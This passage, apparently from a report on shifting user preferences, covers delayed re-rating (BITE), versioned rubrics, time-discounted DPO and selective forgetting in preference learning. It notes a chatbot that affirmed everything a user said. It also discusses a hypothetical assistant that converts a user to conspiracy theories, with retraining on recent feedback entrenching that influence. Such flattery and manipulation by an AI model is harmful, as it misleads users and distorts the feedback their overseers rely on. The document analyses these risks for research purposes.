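1. A language model checks whether a conversation with a chatbot concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework.
2. If so, BITE asks the user to rate the answer on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness.
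3. BITE then watches the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking.
4. When it finds one, it shows the user the old answer and asks for a new rating.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases, falling in 32 and rising in 8. Relevance ratings changed more often, in 54 cases, but a third of those changes were increases.

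Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing five qualities. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the p-value was 0.068. The test gives exactly that value when four people all change in the same direction, so the result probably depends on about half of the participants. More than two-thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework.

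The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. That person's standard may not have changed. The answer was wrong from the start, and the first rating was too high because the participant didn't know this yet. Many thumbs-up ratings may be too high for the same reason, since people usually give them before acting on the answer.

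Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may also have changed how people judged the chatbot. One participant said the repeated questions made them notice that it affirmed everything, and they became more critical as a result. The researchers can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight. A larger study could measure the effect of the questions by asking a random half of users for only the later rating.

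Privacy also limits this method, because BITE has to read email to time its questions. It keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission to share only the part from between the conversation and the email. Even so, three of the eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. BITE also missed conversations on phones and any consequence that produced no email.

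Asking users questions at set times can reveal gradual changes that aren't tied to any event, though most of the answers will show nothing new. It takes fewer questions to find each change if users are asked only after a detectable event, but this leaves out everyone who hasn't experienced such an event. An operator who used only event-based questions would therefore overestimate how often people change their minds.

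### Versioned rubrics and old outputs

If people's criteria have changed, the operator has to revise the measure. For answers that need judgement, the measure is often a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. Suppose a company scores its assistant's reports for style and accuracy. In January, when users cared most about style, style had 70% of the weight. By June they cared more about accuracy, so the company reversed the weights. January's reports average 80 for style and 60 for accuracy, and June's average 80 for style and 70 for accuracy.

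| Rubric | January's reports | June's reports | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (70% style, 30% accuracy) | 74 | 77 | +3 |
| Version 2 (30% style, 70% accuracy) | 66 | 73 | +7 |

The reports improved under both versions of the rubric. But if the company replaced the rubric without rescoring anything, it would compare January's 74 with June's 73 and conclude that the reports had got slightly worse.

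To avoid this, the company can number and date each version, keep its old outputs, and score them again whenever the rubric changes. Anyone can then compare January with June by either rubric. The company should also decide beforehand when it will review the rubric, or it may be tempted to revise it whenever the score is disappointing.

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored the same 270 conversations, from nine OpenAI models, with four versions of a rubric. Every version showed a large improvement at GPT-4.1, of 2.30 to 2.51 points. The size of a small decline at GPT-4o depended heavily on the version, ranging from 0.13 to 0.30 points. The share of models at the top of the scale varied from 33% to 56%. The researchers revised the rubric as they developed it, not because users had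 changed, but a company could use the same check to learn which of its old conclusions still hold after a revision.

Version numbers alone don't make scores comparable. *RARE* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended writing, has a language model rewrite the rubric on a schedule. It uses recent outputs to move the scoring boundaries toward skills that still separate weak scripts from strong ones. Every criterion keeps its identifier and maximum points, and the version number goes up by one. The changes are easy to trace, but a score of 70 may be harder to earn under version 5 than under version 4. The revisions follow the progress of the model being trained, so they would not detect a change in what users want.

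A company that never revises its rubric can compare scores from any two dates, but may be measuring something users no longer care about. Revising the rubric every month keeps it up to date, but the company then has to rescore more and more old outputs to keep a continuous record. A compromise is to keep a small set of criteria permanently and revise the rest. Scores on the permanent criteria form a long record, which is useful as long as the company doesn't mistake it for a measure of current satisfaction.

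If a user's definition of the task has changed, an old answer may fail rescoring for not doing something nobody had requested at the time. A summary that did not check the figures may have counted as complete in January. Scoring it by June's rubric shows whether it would satisfy the user in June, but not whether it did in January. Keeping old conversations for rescoring also means keeping private information for longer, and some users will want it deleted.

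### Giving older comparisons less weight

Developers who train a model on people's preferences also have to decide what to do with old data. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It treats a comparison from two years ago like one from yesterday.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, modified DPO so that older comparisons count for less. They call the result non-stationary DPO. Training minimises this loss:

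loss = Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · (−log σ(hᵢ)), summed over all comparisons i,

where hᵢ = τ · log[π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] − τ · log[π(bᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(bᵢ | xᵢ)].

- xᵢ is the prompt, aᵢ the preferred answer and bᵢ the rejected one.
- π gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ its probability under the starting model.
- hᵢ therefore measures how far training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. The constant τ sets the scale.
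- σ is the logistic curve, which converts hᵢ into a probability between 0 and 1. The term −log σ(hᵢ) is large when the model disagrees with the person's choice.
- tᵢ is the time of the comparison, T is the present, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

With γ = 0.95 and T = 101, a comparison from step 100 has a weight of 1, one from step 90 has 0.60, one from step 50 has 0.08, and one from step 1 has 0.006.

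Suppose a company collects the same number of comparisons between a detailed answer and a short one at each of 100 steps. Users prefer the detailed answer for the first 80 steps and the short one for the last 20. The model learns whichever preference has more total weight. A sliding window, the main alternative, drops all comparisons from before a certain date and weights the rest equally.

| Method | Weight in favour of short answers | Precision, in equally weighted steps |
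|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 20% | 100 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 29% | 92 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | 65% | 39 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 88% | 19 |
| Window of the last 50 steps | 40% | 50 |
| Window of the last 20 steps | 100% | 20 |

The right-hand column shows how giving older data less weight reduces precision. With γ = 0.95, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted steps, even if nobody's preferences have changed. A window of exactly 20 steps is ideal in this example, but we can choose it only because we know when the change happened.

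Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated drift. In a small mathematical test, preferences stayed fixed for a third of the time, changed gradually, then stayed fixed again. Discounting and sliding windows both predicted current preferences much better than ordinary DPO. The two ended up about equally accurate, but discounting needed fewer training steps, even when the window had the ideal length.

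The researchers then trained Llama 2, a small language model. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of people in the US to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO identified the currently preferred answer over 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In other tests, automatic scoring models supplied the preferences, and the researchers switched from one model to another partway through. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached about 20 points when the switch was recent and reversed most of the preferences. When the preferences didn't change, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

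These tests show that the method can follow a change with a known pattern, but not how much it would help with real users, because none of the tests involved a person changing their mind.

### Choosing a discount, and keeping what is still valid

A developer has to choose γ before knowing how much preferences will change. Son and colleagues' theory recommends

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T)),

where B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and T is the number of steps. With four features and 100 steps, a limit of 1 gives γ = 0.95 and a limit of 4 gives 0.9. The theory assumes that the developer knows B, which would normally require following users first.

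Final accuracy in the mathematical test was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, which is somewhat reassuring. But in the tests with a switch from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch. A company would not know that date, so its results could be worse.

Discounting also reduces the weight of old feedback that is still valid. If a company collected all its comparisons of medical answers around step 10, 100 of them would now have about as much weight as one new comparison. Users who have come to prefer short answers probably still want correct medical advice.

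*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this by forgetting selectively. The software, developed at Amazon Web Services, leaves the language models unchanged and chooses which of several models' answers to show. It predicts how the user will rate each answer and tracks how uncertain its estimates are for different features of answers. When a prediction is off by more than that user's recent average error, the software raises the uncertainty for that answer's features and tries more alternatives for them, while leaving its certainty about other features unchanged.

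They tested it on a dataset of 1,500 people's ratings of 21 language models, after artificially changing some users' preferences. With moderate drift, it scored 4 points higher than always showing the answer with the best predicted rating. It also beat sliding windows and uniform discounting by 3 to 10 points. A model that stopped learning before the change did worse than choosing at random. These results support the objection that uniform forgetting wastes valid feedback, although the comparison didn't include non-stationary DPO itself.

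The software relearns after any unusually large error, which happened in about 40% of interactions. Some of those errors must reflect inconsistent ratings rather than changed preferences. The relearning didn't hurt performance when preferences were stable, but the test can't show how well the software would work for people who change their ratings for many different reasons over several months.

Another approach is to compare only ratings given close together. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains agents on scores that people give in real time. It turns ten scores from the same five seconds into up to 45 comparisons, assuming that the person's standard stayed the same for that long, and ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale. Comparing only nearby scores protects against a rising standard, for the reason given in the earlier example of links and named sources. It doesn't help when the criteria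 change, because comparisons from early and late in training can still conflict.

### Considered changes and unwanted influence

All of these training methods detect or assume a change without identifying its cause. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for training language models continually, therefore describes the problem as a choice about which values to keep, update or apply only in certain contexts. Giving new data more weight favours the most recent values, whatever caused the change.

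This can make unwanted influence worse. Bob, from the earlier example, objects to conspiracy theories until an assistant converts him. If he objects for 80 steps and approves for the next 20, the weights in the table above apply to him too. Ordinary DPO would still give 80% of the weight to his objections, but with γ = 0.95, 65% of the weight would favour showing him conspiracy theories. Non-stationary DPO trains on stored data, so it doesn't optimise for converting anyone. But a company that retrained its assistant on recent feedback every month would repeatedly reinforce whatever influence the last version had.

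Even without influence, recent choices aren't always better. In the kidney study, some people relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have settled on what mattered to them, or grown tired and chosen less carefully. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommends asking people for their reasons.

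The reason a user's view changed can sometimes justify discarding an old rating, as when BITE's user learned that the workplace policy had been repealed. A developer could discount old feedback only when users explain what changed, but this would require many more questions, and none of these studies has tried it. It also would not solve the hardest cases, because someone whom an assistant has gradually persuaded to want less from it may sincerely explain and endorse the change.
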